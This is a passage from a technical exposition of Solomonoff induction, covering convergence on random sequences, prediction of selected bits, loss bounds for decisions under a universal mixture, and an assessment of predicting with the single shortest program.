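$M(1|x)$ can't go to zero, because the fair coin is also a component and keeps a positive share along $\alpha$. So $M$ loses at least some fixed fraction of its probability before every 0, and its two forecasts can't both tend to 1/2. For a sequence drawn from a computable measure, the lost fractions have a finite sum with probability 1, but along $\alpha$ their sum is infinite.

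That leaves open whether the forecasts for the symbols that occur converge, which is much harder to decide. Lattimore and Hutter prove that they don't tend to 1/2 by showing that $\alpha$ could otherwise be compressed. If they did, one could change some of the 0s in $\alpha$ to 1s and still recover the original. Where a 1 might be a changed 0, the decoder would track two rising estimates, one of which passes its threshold only if the 1 is original and the other only if it was a 0. A little extra information would handle the exceptions. The altered sequence would have noticeably more than half 1s at arbitrarily late points, so it would have a shorter description. With 55% 1s, for example, a million symbols take only about 993,000 bits. But a random sequence like $\alpha$ can't have such short descriptions.

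*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the Hutter–Muchnik argument and one of the Lattimore–Hutter arguments beyond the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition. It is still not known whether a universal semimeasure that isn't a mixture could converge on all random sequences.

These failures seem to matter very little for forecasting. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on the 2-random sequences, and a fair coin produces one of these with probability 1. A 2-random sequence passes every randomness test that a program could carry out if it had access to the answer to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Such a program could compute $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ isn't 2-random. The failures do show that Martin-Löf randomness isn't sufficient for $M$ to converge.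 It isn't necessary either, because Hutter and Muchnik show that every universal semimeasure also converges on some sequences that aren't random.

In a simpler example, the ratio stays bounded but the forecasts don't converge to the true probabilities. Hutter considered definitions of randomness in which another mixture replaces $M$. One such mixture gives equal weight to two coins that land 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4. After every even number of tosses, both coins assign the same probability to the sequence 010101…, so the mixture's ratio to either coin stays bounded and the sequence counts as random for both. But the forecast for a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 and approaches neither 1/4 nor 3/4. For classes of coins, convergence holds if the class is dense and fails if it has gaps like the one between 1/4 and 3/4.

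### A predictor that converges on all of them

Hutter and Muchnik also built a lower semicomputable predictor $W$ that converges on every random sequence of every computable measure. They start from $D$, a mixture of all computable measures in which the measure at position $i$ on Levin's list has weight $i^{-6}2^{-i}$. If a program can approximate a predictor's total error from below, then a bound on the expected total error implies a bound on the total error on each random sequence. The second bound is larger by a factor that grows like $2^d$, where $d$ is the sequence's randomness deficiency. This argument works for mixtures of finitely many computable measures, and $D$ is a limit of such mixtures.

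The resulting bound on $D$'s total Hellinger distance from $\mu$ is of order $i^7\,2^{i+d}$. It is exponential in the deficiency $d$ and doubly exponential in the complexity of $\mu$, since the position $i$ can itself be exponential in $K(\mu)$. A measure with a 10-bit description may be at about position 1000, which makes the bound larger than $10^{300}$. For the same measure, the bound on $M$'s expected total is about 7.

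$D$ mixes only the computable measures, so it isn't lower semicomputable. $W$ avoids this problem by mixing all lower semicomputable semimeasures after truncating them. It keeps each semimeasure only up to the greatest length $n$ at which its values for all strings of length $n$ add up to more than $1 - 1/n$, and sets it to zero on longer strings. A measure is never truncated, because its values add up to 1 at every length. A semimeasure such as $\nu$, whose values add up to 5/8 at every length, is set to zero after two symbols, because 5/8 is more than 1/2 but less than 2/3. In the long run only measures influence the forecasts, and $W$ approaches $D$ on every random sequence, though nobody has established how fast.

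$W$ still dominates every computable measure, so it also converges in mean sum. But its weights are much smaller than $M$'s, so for the measure at position 1000, the bound on the expected total is about 730 instead of 7. $W$ also fails to dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so it isn't close to $M$. It seems a poor choice for someone who only wants good forecasts with probability 1.

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes another solution. At each step, the forecaster uses only the computable measure that best explains the data so far, roughly one with a short description that gives the data high probability. The expected sum of squared errors stays bounded, and so does the actual sum along every random sequence.

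### When only some symbols follow a rule

In the sequence 00 11 11 00 11…, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Suppose the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon predict the even bits, but Solomonoff's theorem applies only if a computable measure generates the odd bits too. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed this as a case where it was unknown whether Solomonoff's method works.

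The question matters for classification. Suppose the sequence alternates between images of handwritten characters and the characters' names. A fairly simple rule may map each image to its name even if no computable measure describes which images appear.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that $M$ learns such rules if its forecasts are normalised to sum to 1. Suppose the rule is a program that reads the past bits and either predicts the next one or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all of them are right, then the probability that normalised $M$ gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. The rule only has to give an answer along the actual sequence. For example, the sequence might alternate between programs that halt and the first bit that each of them prints. Running each program gives the bit that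 follows it, although no procedure could decide for every possible program what it prints, if anything.

The proof bounds the weight of the programs that follow the actual sequence and then print the wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, we can run such a program and stop it as soon as it breaks the rule, which turns it into a program that prints one particular string and halts. The total weight of such programs for a string $x$ is at most a constant times $k(x) = 2^{-K(x)}$, and changing the last bit of $x$ changes $k(x)$ by at most a constant factor. So the share of the wrong bit is at most a constant times $k(x)/M(x)$, where $x$ now ends in the right bit. This ratio tends to zero along every sequence. Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result by four other mathematicians for this last step.

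Without normalisation, $M$ can fail to predict even a bit that repeats the one before it. Suppose we build a string $z$ step by step, and whenever the estimate of $M$ for one of the two continuations exceeds $2^{-n}$, we extend $z$ by the other bit. Each extension uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the available probability, so the process must stop, and both continuations of the final $z$ then have values of at most $2^{-n}$. But $z$ has a value of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program can compute it from $n$ by running this process. With $n = 100$, leaving constants aside, the total probability $M$ gives to $z$ continuing at all is below $2^{-85}$. Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and then write every bit twice. At infinitely many of the repeated bits, $M$'s forecasts lose a fixed share of their probability to programs that output nothing further, so the correct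 bit doesn't get a value near 1.

According to them, all earlier prediction results had held with or without normalisation. The failure is fairly mild, though, because the value of the right bit stays above a positive constant. Normalising also never changes which bit is more likely, so a forecaster who always picks the more likely bit is eventually right every time.

### How large the errors can be

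Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a bound on the total error on the ruled bits, perhaps one proportional to the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that no finite bound exists, even for repeated bits. By the error they mean the normalised probability of the bit that the rule forbids. There is a sequence of repeated bits on which the errors among the first $N$ bits add up, for infinitely many $N$, to at least a constant times

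$$\frac{\log N}{\log\log N}.$$

The fraction grows very slowly, from about 4.6 for a million bits to about 7.5 for a trillion. The total can't grow much faster than $\log^2 N$ on any sequence.

If we raise each error to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1 before adding, the sum is always finite, so the errors tend to zero. Errors of $1/n$ behave in this way, since their sum is infinite but their squares add up to about 1.6. The same method shows that the powers of $k(x)/M(x)$ have a finite sum along every sequence, which proves the unpublished result that Lattimore and colleagues needed.

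For a rule with a program of $L$ bits, however, the bound on this sum is of the order of $L^{2\gamma}2^{\gamma L}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for rules in general. They do prove one for classifiers, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and a program of $L$ bits computes each label within a fixed computable time limit. That bound is of the order of $L^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}L$. Here are the bounds without their unknown constant factors:

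| Program length (bits) | Whole sequence computable, sum of errors | General rule, sum of squared errors | Time-bounded classifier, sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ |
| 100 | 69 | $10^{68}$ | $2\times10^9$ |
| 500 | 347 | $10^{312}$ | $8\times10^{11}$ |

Hutter considers a total of $2^{500}$ too large to wait for, and by that standard the bound for general rules guarantees nothing useful for a 500-bit rule. The classifier bound is also large, but it grows at a manageable rate and doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example, a short program can tell black-and-white films from colour films, but any realistic probability measure over films would be enormously complex, and Solomonoff's bound would include all of that complexity.

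### Alice and Bob

Both kinds of result come from a game. Alice and Bob each keep a semimeasure, $A$ and $B$, which starts at zero. They take turns, and on each turn a player may raise finitely many values but never lower any. Alice tries to put probability on strings that break the rule, while Bob tries to put enough on the strings that lead up to them. She wins if, along some infinite sequence that obeys the rule,

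$$\sum \left(\frac{A(\text{past followed by the forbidden bit})}{B(\text{past followed by 0}) + B(\text{past followed by 1})}\right)^{\gamma} > s,$$

where the sum runs over the places at which the rule forbids a bit. Bob wins if he can go on replying for ever without this happening.

Suppose Bob has a computable winning strategy. Let Alice's moves be the rising estimates of $M$. Bob's replies then define a lower semicomputable semimeasure $B$, which $M$ dominates with a constant of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the rule. Replacing $B$ by $M$ in the denominator therefore increases each term by at most a factor of about $2^{K}$, which gives the exponential bound. If instead Alice has a suitable winning strategy, let Bob's moves be the estimates of $M$. Then $M$ dominates Alice's semimeasure, so it gives forbidden bits nearly as much probability as her semimeasure does.

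For a single rule, the game has a simpler form. Alice places weights $w(x)$ on strings, with a total of at most 1, and Bob must keep the sum of $(w(x)/B(x))^\gamma$ along every infinite sequence below $s$. Take $\gamma = s = 1$. Alice opens with a weight of 1/4 on the string 0 and another 1/4 on 00. Bob has to satisfy

$$\frac{1/4}{B(0)} + \frac{1/4}{B(00)} \le 1,$$

and since $B(00)$ can't exceed $B(0)$, he needs $B(0) \ge 1/2$. If he makes $B(0)$ larger than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining weight of 1/2 there and wins. If he chooses exactly 1/2, then $B(00)$ must be 1/2 as well, which leaves at most 1/2 for 01 at any later time. Alice puts her 1/2 on 01, and the sum along that branch is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. Had Bob known her plan in advance he could have coped, but he can't take back probability that he has already committed.

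Alice can nest such traps, a technique that Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt from a 2016 proof by Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok. To force the sum up to $s$, she needs strings of length exponential in $s$, so the total error grows only about as fast as $\log N$.

Bob has a simple defence when $\gamma > 1$. For each $i$, he allows fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ places on any branch at which the ratio $w(x)/B(x)$ exceeds $2^{-i}$. When Alice reaches that number, he adds just enough probability to bring the count back below it. The places with a ratio of about $2^{-i}$ then contribute at most about $i(i+1)2^{i}\cdot2^{-\gamma i}$ to the sum. The total of these bounds over all $i$ is finite for every $\gamma > 1$, but not for $\gamma = 1$.

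### Why classifiers are easier

If Bob played against each classifier's rule separately, he would have to divide his probability among about $2^L$ programs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov instead use an idea from the halving algorithm, which predicts whatever most of the remaining candidate rules predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so the algorithm makes only about $L$ mistakes. Similarly, Bob follows the most popular label at each step. He puts the classifiers that disagree with it in a second group, those that disagree with the second group's most popular label in a third, and so on. At any point, each group has at most half as many classifiers as the one before, so $L$ groups are enough. Bob needs the time limit to make the list of classifiers computable, because it lets him use a default answer for any program that takes too long.

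The sum of errors, without raising them to a power, can be infinite even for classifiers, such as the rule that every label is 0. This happens because $M$ has to predict the inputs as well as the labels. Surprising inputs shrink $M$'s value for the whole past, and a program that has those inputs built in but then prints a wrong label can make up a noticeable share of what is left. An online semimeasure avoids this by taking the inputs as given and assigning probabilities only to the labels. With the universal online semimeasure, the errors for a classifier of complexity $K$ add up to at most $\ln 2 \cdot K$ plus a constant, with or without normalisation. The proof is the same as for computable sequences, except that the product of forecasts leaves out the inputs. The online version is therefore the better choice for someone who knows in advance which symbols matter.

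What happens when a rule determines only the probabilities of some bits is a further question, which Lattimore and colleagues left open.

### A sunrise problem with extra information

If the sun has risen on each of the last $N$ days, how likely is it to rise every day from now on? With 0 for a sunrise and nothing else in the record, $M$'s answer tends to 1 as $N$ grows. Bauwens and Kuznetsov change the problem by putting the sunrises in the even positions and some other piece of information in each odd position. For certain streams of this other information, the errors on the sunrise bits have an infinite sum. Writing $e_n$ for the normalised probability that the sun fails to rise on day $n$, we get

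$$\prod_{n=N}^{\infty}(1-e_n) \le \exp\Big(-\sum_{n=N}^{\infty} e_n\Big) = 0$$

for every $N$. The chance of failure on the next day still tends to zero. Laplace's rule behaves in the same way on an unbroken run of wet days.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who watch the sunrises and predict with $M$. One also sees random data, and becomes confident that the sun will always rise. The other has a black box that produces a new piece of information every day, with no stated connection to the sun. This person may become convinced that some day the sun will not rise, yet never has reason to worry that it won't rise tomorrow.

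The product multiplies forecasts along one stream of data that the second person doesn't know in advance, so it is an ordinary expectation only for a pessimist who is sure that the box will produce the most frightening stream. No program can compute such a stream, and every computable measure gives the set of all such streams probability 0. The second person also knows from the start which bits describe the sunrises, and could avoid the problem by using the online version. Someone who worries about several catastrophes at once can't do this, because the same bits can be evidence about one catastrophe and part of another.

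## From good predictions to good decisions

People mostly want forecasts so that they can act on them. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, an error in the forecast matters only if it leads to a worse choice. If the predictions converge to the true probabilities, the decisions become as good as they can be. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone can choose well every day using probabilities that are badly wrong.

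### Losses and the decision rule

A loss function gives a number $\ell(a,y)$ for each outcome $a$ and action $y$. The losses must be bounded, and we can then rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. In Hutter's version of the umbrella example, the losses are:

| Action | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

Rain costs something even with an umbrella, because sun is nicer than rain. As before, someone who acts on a predictor $b$ chooses the action with the smallest expected loss according to $b$, which is

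$$\sum_a b(a|x_{<t})\,\ell(a,y).$$

If the forecast probability of rain is $z$, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2z$ for the umbrella and $z$ for the sunglasses. At a forecast of 10%, the sunglasses are better, with an expected loss of 0.10 against 0.12. At 20%, the umbrella is better, with 0.14 against 0.20. The better choice changes at $z = 1/8$. With two outcomes and two actions there is always such a threshold, unless one action is at least as good in both cases. Here an unnecessary umbrella adds 0.1 to the loss and a missing one adds 0.7, so the threshold is $0.1/(0.1+0.7)$.

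All this assumes that carrying the umbrella doesn't change the weather. Accepting a higher loss today then can't reduce later losses, so minimising the expected loss each day also minimises the expected total. This no longer holds for agents whose actions affect what they see next.

Self-optimisation compares the predictor's user with an informed person who follows the same rule but knows $\mu$. Even the informed person sometimes gets wet, so only the user's excess loss over the informed person's has to go to zero.

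### Why convergence is enough

Fix a day and a record of past weather. Write $\mu_a$ for the true probability of symbol $a$ and $b_a$ for the predictor's value. Let $y$ be the action that the predictor's user takes, and $y^*$ the action that is best under the true probabilities. The excess loss is

$$\sum_a \mu_a\big(\ell(a,y) - \ell(a,y^*)\big).$$

The user chose $y$ because it looked at least as good as $y^*$ according to $b$, so $\sum_a b_a\big(\ell(a,y^*) - \ell(a,y)\big) \ge 0$. Adding this to the excess can only make it larger. Since two losses differ by at most 1, we get

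$$\text{excess} \;\le\; \sum_a (\mu_a - b_a)\big(\ell(a,y) - \ell(a,y^*)\big) \;\le\; \sum_a |\mu_a - b_a|.$$

Hutter gives this argument in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% but the forecast is 10%. The user wears sunglasses and has an expected loss of 0.20 instead of 0.14, an excess of 0.06. The middle sum is 0.08 and the last is 0.2.

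If the errors on the right go to zero, so does the excess. The proof doesn't require the values $b_a$ to sum to 1 or to come from a semimeasure, so it covers every candidate predictor. Convergence in mean sum also carries over from predictions to losses, because with $N$ symbols the square of the summed error is at most $N$ times the sum of the squared errors.

The actions themselves needn't converge. If the true chance of rain is exactly 1/8, forecasts of 0.124 and 0.126 lead to different choices, and the user may switch between them forever. But both choices then have an expected loss of 0.125, so switching doesn't increase the expected loss.

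Hutter shows that, for a mixture with weight $w(\mu)$ on the true environment, the expected squares of the daily excesses add up to at most $2D$, where $D = \ln(1/w(\mu))$. If the environment takes 20 bits to describe and has weight $2^{-20}$, $D$ is about 13.9. The expected number of days with an excess above 0.1 is then at most about 2,770.

### The total loss

A limit on the sum of squares doesn't limit the sum itself. An earlier result by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder bounds the total excess over $n$ days by $\sqrt{2nD}$. This keeps growing with $n$ even when the informed person loses almost nothing. Hutter's bound depends instead on $L$, the total expected loss of the informed person. If $L_\xi$ is the total for a user of the mixture, then

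$$L_\xi - L \;\le\; D + \sqrt{4LD + D^2} \;\le\; 2D + 2\sqrt{LD}.$$

The proof of the second, slightly weaker bound begins with a single day. For any $A > 0$, Hutter shows that the user's expected loss that day is at most $1+A$ times the informed person's, plus $2 + 1/A$ times the day's relative entropy. Adding up the days gives

$$L_\xi \le (1+A)\,L + \Big(2 + \frac1A\Big)D.$$

A small $A$ makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is $A = \sqrt{D/L}$, where $AL$ and $D/A$ both equal $\sqrt{LD}$.

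For $L = 1000$ and the 20-bit environment, the simpler bound gives $27.7 + 235.5$, or about 263, and the sharper one gives 250. If it rains on 20% of days, the informed person always carries an umbrella and takes almost 20 years to lose 1000. Over that period, Merhav and Feder's bound allows an excess of 445. The table shows the sharper bound for other values of $L$ and for an environment of 500 bits.

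| Informed loss $L$ | Excess, 20 bits | Share of $L$ | Excess, 500 bits | Share of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | – | 693 | – |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 1,574 | 157% |
| 100,000 | 2,369 | 2.4% | 12,126 | 12% |
| 10,000,000 | 23,562 | 0.24% | 118,088 | 1.2% |

The user's excess loss may grow forever, but more slowly than $L$, so the ratio of the user's total loss to the informed person's goes to 1. If the informed person's total loss is finite, the user's is finite too. Since nobody can expect to lose less than the informed person, the same bound limits how far any other predictor can beat the mixture in this environment.

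The bound needs only the relative entropy between $\mu$ and the mixture, which dominance keeps below $D$. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends this last step from finite to countable alphabets, such as the whole numbers.

Hutter applies the result to a game with two dice. One die has two black and four white faces, and the other has four black and two white. In each round the dealer picks a die by some fixed rule, for example one based on the digits of π. The player stakes 3 dollars on a colour and gets back 5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule wins two rounds out of three and makes a third of a dollar per round on average. A player who doesn't know it but bets according to the universal prior also reaches an expected profit, after at most about $330\,D$ rounds. For a rule of 20 bits that is roughly 4,600 rounds, ignoring additive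 constants. The number is large because the average gain is small compared with the 5-dollar difference between a win and a loss, so the player needs many rounds to tell the pattern from the noise.

These results hold on average when $\mu$ generates the data. Prediction with expert advice instead combines the forecasts of a fixed pool of experts and limits how much its loss exceeds that of the best expert on every sequence. The first bound of this form, from 1997, was $2.8 \ln E + 4\sqrt{L \ln E}$ for $E$ experts, where $L$ is now the loss of the best expert. With about a million experts and $L = 1000$, it allows an excess of about 510. That is roughly twice Hutter's figure, but the bound needs no assumption about where the data come from. It is of little use, however, if all the experts predict poorly.

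### When the bound is tight

A better proof cannot remove the square root in general, as Hutter's counterexample shows. It uses the simplest loss function, where the forecaster guesses the next symbol and loses 1 for each wrong guess. Suppose the chance of rain each day is either 52.5% or 47.5%, and every possible pattern of such chances over 10,000 days is a separate environment with equal weight. Past weather then gives no information about the next day, so the mixture always forecasts 1/2. Both guesses look equally good to its user, who in the worst case breaks the tie by guessing "dry" every day. If the chance of rain is in fact always 52.5%, the user expects 5,250 wrong guesses and the informed person 4,750. The relative entropy over the whole period is about 12.5, which gives a bound of just over 500 on the excess, compared with an actual excess of 500.

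Other predictors can do only a little better on this class. Averaged over all the environments, any predictor guesses wrong half the time, so in at least one environment it makes 5,000 or more errors, an excess of at least 250. Hutter did not know whether the remaining gap, a factor of two, could be closed.

The example shows that the formula can't be improved as a function of the relative entropy, but it doesn't show that a 20-bit environment can really lead to 250 extra errors. Each of its environments has a weight of only $2^{-10000}$, so the bound computed from the weight alone would have allowed far more errors than there are days. A second example of Hutter's comes closer to showing that an environment with a large weight can lead to many extra errors. It has just two environments, whose chances of rain lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and slowly approach it. The excess there grows like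 $\sqrt{LD}$, apart from a factor of $1/\ln n$.

In both examples the true probabilities stay close to the threshold, where it is hard to tell which action is better. If they keep a fixed distance from it, the total excess is finite. With the umbrella and a constant 20% chance of rain, the user makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is at least 0.075 too low. Each such day adds at least 0.011 to the total squared error, which for the 20-bit environment can't exceed 13.9 on average. So on average there are at most about 1,230 such days, and since each adds 0.06 to the excess, the total stays below 74 however long the record gets. The general bound, which doesn't use the distance from the threshold, was 250 after 20 years and keeps growing.

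### Pareto optimality

The loss bounds compare the mixture with a predictor that uses $\mu$. Pareto optimality, a term from economics, compares it with every other predictor. The mixture is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one, where doing better means having a smaller loss.

To prove that the mixture is Pareto optimal, suppose that a better predictor exists. Its total loss, averaged over the environments using the mixture's weights, would be lower than the mixture's because all the weights are positive. But this weighted average is a predictor's expected loss when the mixture generates the data. The mixture's user chooses actions that minimise that expected loss, so no better predictor can exist.

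The same calculation limits how much a rival can improve on the mixture in one environment if it does worse in one other. If its loss is higher by 1 in a 30-bit environment, its loss in a 20-bit environment can be lower by at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. If its loss is instead higher by 1 in the 20-bit environment, its loss in the 30-bit one might be lower by up to 1,024.

Pareto optimality is a minimal demand, as Hutter says, because every mixture with positive weights satisfies it, even one that gives the true environment a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and may take very long to learn. It therefore doesn't help us choose the weights, whereas the loss bound at least gets worse as the true environment's weight shrinks. Pareto optimality also depends on how we measure performance. The mixture is Pareto optimal for squared errors, relative entropy and the losses from decisions, but not for the sum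 of the absolute errors of its forecasts.

### Good decisions from wrong probabilities

With two actions, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the predicted probability falls. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* makes the same point about deciding whether to cancel a flight.

In the setting of this 2025 paper, the best policy is to act exactly when the true probability, given the forecast, is above a fixed threshold. If the true chance of rain is 40%, and this is above the threshold, users who receive forecasts of 13%, 40% and 99% all take an umbrella and have the same expected loss.

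Hutter gives an extreme example, a predictor that assigns rain a probability of 1 whenever the true probability is above the threshold and 0 whenever it is below. Its user decides as well as someone who knows $\mu$. But if it rains at random on 40% of days, the predictor forecasts rain with probability 1 every day and never gets closer to 0.4.

Such a predictor works for one person's losses but can fail for another's. Someone who finds umbrellas a nuisance and takes one only when the chance of rain is above 50% would carry it every day unnecessarily. Real forecasts raise the same issue. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which covers weather-dependent decisions, points out that a forecast has to be well calibrated only at probabilities where two actions have the same expected loss. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Where one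 action is clearly better, errors in the probabilities do no harm.

### Why finer choices expose the errors

More actions mean more thresholds, and so fewer wrong forecasts that happen to give the right choice. An example of Hutter's shows this well. In weather terms, a person can go out unprotected, take a light raincoat or wear full rain gear:

| Action | Dry | Rainy | Best when the chance of rain is |
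|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 1 | below 3/8 |
| Raincoat | 3/8 | 3/8 | between 3/8 and 7/16 |
| Full rain gear | 2/3 | 0 | above 7/16 |

Let the true chance of rain be 2/5. If the raincoat is unavailable, the other two actions both have an expected loss of 0.4, so even a wrong forecast cannot increase the expected loss. With the raincoat available, the best expected loss is 0.375. Some predictors, such as the shortest-program quantity $m$ after normalisation, can never give a forecast strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. A user of such a predictor never picks the raincoat, so their expected loss stays 0.025 above the best possible every day, indefinitely.

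In the limit, the action can be any number $y$ between 0 and 1. Under quadratic loss, $(x-y)^2$ for an outcome $x$ of 0 or 1, the best action is to name the probability of a 1. If the forecast is $z$ and the true probability is $p$, the excess loss is

$$p(1-z)^2 + (1-p)z^2 - p(1-p) = (z-p)^2.$$

Every forecast error now adds to the loss, and the losses converge only if the forecasts do. But a continuous range of actions doesn't guarantee this. Under absolute loss, $|x-y|$, the best action is 0 if the probability of rain is below 1/2 and 1 if it is above. The actions in between are never better than both of these, so the problem reduces to one with two actions and a threshold of 1/2.

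Quadratic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probability. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a scoring rule is proper exactly when it gives the losses of someone who acts on the forecast in some decision problem. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states the same correspondence for bounded scores and bounded payoffs. The umbrella table therefore also defines a proper scoring rule, but under it many false reports have the same expected loss as the true probability.

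Whether good decisions imply good probabilities depends on how many loss functions we consider. A predictor that is self-optimising for every bounded loss function is also self-optimising for quadratic loss, so its normalised forecasts must converge, although the scale of its raw values remains undetermined. Self-optimisation for a single loss function does not guarantee convergence in general. To show that a candidate decides badly, we therefore have to find losses for which its errors lead to the wrong action, not just show that its probabilities fail to converge.

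## A worked assessment: predicting with the single shortest program

$M$ adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the record so far. The shortest of these programs has the largest weight, so we might keep only that one and predict with $m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$. Hutter checked this predictor against all eight properties. It has most of them but lacks additivity, so it can fail when the data are noisy.

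### Occam's razor as a predictor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an explanation is a program that prints the data, the simplest explanation is the shortest such program. The minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models, turns this advice into a rule for choosing the description that needs the fewest bits. In the one-part version, the description is a single program that prints the data exactly. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, conclude that "data compression is almost always the best strategy", both for choosing a hypothesis and for predicting.

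To predict in this way, append each possible symbol to the record and see which of the extended records has the shortest program. This is the same as acting on $m$ when every wrong guess costs 1. The expected loss of guessing $y$ is then the sum of the values of all other symbols, so the best guess is the symbol with the largest $m(y|x) = m(xy)/m(x)$. All symbols share the denominator, and the largest $m(xy)$ belongs to the smallest $Km(xy)$. Hence

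$$\arg\max_y\, m(y|x) = \arg\min_y\, Km(xy).$$

On the toy machine with three programs, the shortest program for 00 is 1 bit long and the shortest for 01 is 2 bits long, so after a 0 the rule predicts another 0.

Vitányi and Li themselves give a reason for caution about predicting with only the shortest program. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far makes the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the right forecast is the average of the two hypotheses weighted by their probabilities, which is 4/9. $m$ uses only the shortest program, so it leaves out the weighted average over programs that $M$ takes.

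### What dominance gives without additivity

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply to $m$, because $m$ isn't a semimeasure. Hutter proves a weaker theorem for predictors of this kind, which covers only deterministic environments. Let $b$ be any function with $b(\epsilon) = 1$ whose forecasts are ratios of string values, and suppose that $b(x) \ge a\,M(x)$ for all $x$ and some $a > 0$. The one-line proof that $M$ learns the symbols of a computable sequence never used additivity, so it works for $b$ too:

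$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 - b(x_t|x_{<t})\big) \le -\ln b(x_{1:n}) \le \ln 2 \cdot KM(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac1a.$$

On a computable sequence, the right-hand side stays bounded. If $b$ is monotone, no term on the left is negative, so the values of the symbols that occur must tend to 1. Without monotonicity, values above 1 can cancel values below 1, as happens when $b$ halves $M$ after every wet day and the weather alternates.

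So dominance and monotonicity together are enough for on-sequence convergence. But a predictor that gives every symbol the value 1 has both properties, and its on-sequence error is zero from the first day. In a desert where it never rains, it gives both dry weather and rain the value 1. After normalising, the chance of rain is 1/2 every day, so someone who uses Hutter's umbrella table carries an umbrella every day.

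To rule out such predictors, the theorem adds an upper bound, $b(x) \le c\,M(x)$ for all $x$. The value of a wrong symbol $\bar x_t$ then satisfies

$$b(\bar x_t|x_{<t}) = \frac{b(x_{<t}\bar x_t)}{b(x_{<t})} \le \frac{c\,M(x_{<t}\bar x_t)}{a\,M(x_{<t})} = \frac{c}{a}\,M(\bar x_t|x_{<t}).$$

$M$ is a semimeasure, so its values for wrong symbols add up to at most $\ln 2 \cdot KM$, and those of $b$ add up to at most $c/a$ times as much. The constant function 1 is not bounded above by any constant multiple of $M$, because the $M$-values of the $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$ add up to at most 1, so some of them become arbitrarily small as $n$ grows.

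The theorem can't extend to noisy environments as it stands, because the function that halves $M$ after rain satisfies both bounds and still mispredicts the fair coin. Hutter suggests that a version for noisy environments may hold under some mild extra assumption, but doesn't know of such an assumption.

### The checklist for m

| Property | Does $m$ have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | In part | $M(x)/m(x)$ is at most about $Km(x)^2$, and it stays bounded along random sequences |
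| Dominance | Over the computable measures | It fails for $M$, and so for the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures |
| Monotonicity | Yes | A program that prints $xa$ also prints $x$ |
| Semimeasure | No | The extensions of a string can get more than the string |
| Chain rule | Yes | The forecasts are ratios by definition |
| Lower semicomputability | Yes | Running all programs in parallel turns up shorter and shorter ones that print $x$ |
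| Convergence | On computable sequences | It can fail under noise |
| Self-optimisation | On computable sequences | It can fail under noise |

The failure of additivity matters much more than the failure to dominate $M$. On the toy machine, the string 0 has value 1/2, but its extensions 00 and 01 have values 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4.

On a computable sequence, additivity fails at almost every step. $Km(x_{1:t})$ is a whole number that never falls as $t$ grows and never exceeds the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. If that program is 500 bits long, $Km$ can rise at most 500 times. At every other step, the predictor gives the extension that occurs the same value as the string before it. Additivity would then require the other extension to have value zero, but its value is positive because every finite string has some program. So additivity holds at no more than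 500 steps, however long the sequence.

The same counting argument applies to sequences with a little randomness. Suppose a sequence follows a simple rule except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where a coin toss determines the symbol. A program for the first million symbols needs to contain only the rule and the thousand coin tosses, so additivity holds at about a thousand steps at most and fails at the rest.

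### Computable sequences: the right symbol

Since $m$ is monotone and its values are powers of 1/2, each of its conditional predictions is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of 1/2. The predictions for the symbols that actually occur multiply to $2^{-Km(x_{1:n})}$. Each of these that is not 1 is at most 1/2, so it adds at least one bit to $Km$. Therefore at most $Km(x_{1:\infty})$ of them differ from 1, where $Km(x_{1:\infty})$ is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence.

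For a 500-bit program, this means that $m$ makes at most 500 imperfect predictions of the right symbol, and the rest are perfect. $M$ never gives any symbol a probability of exactly 1, because it loses some mass after every string. The bound on total error is also a little lower for $m$, at 250 compared with 347 for $M$. This is because $1-p$ is at most $-\tfrac12\log_2 p$ when $p$ is a power of 1/2, so the on-sequence errors of $m$ add up to at most half of $Km$.

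But the desert example showed how little such a record can mean.

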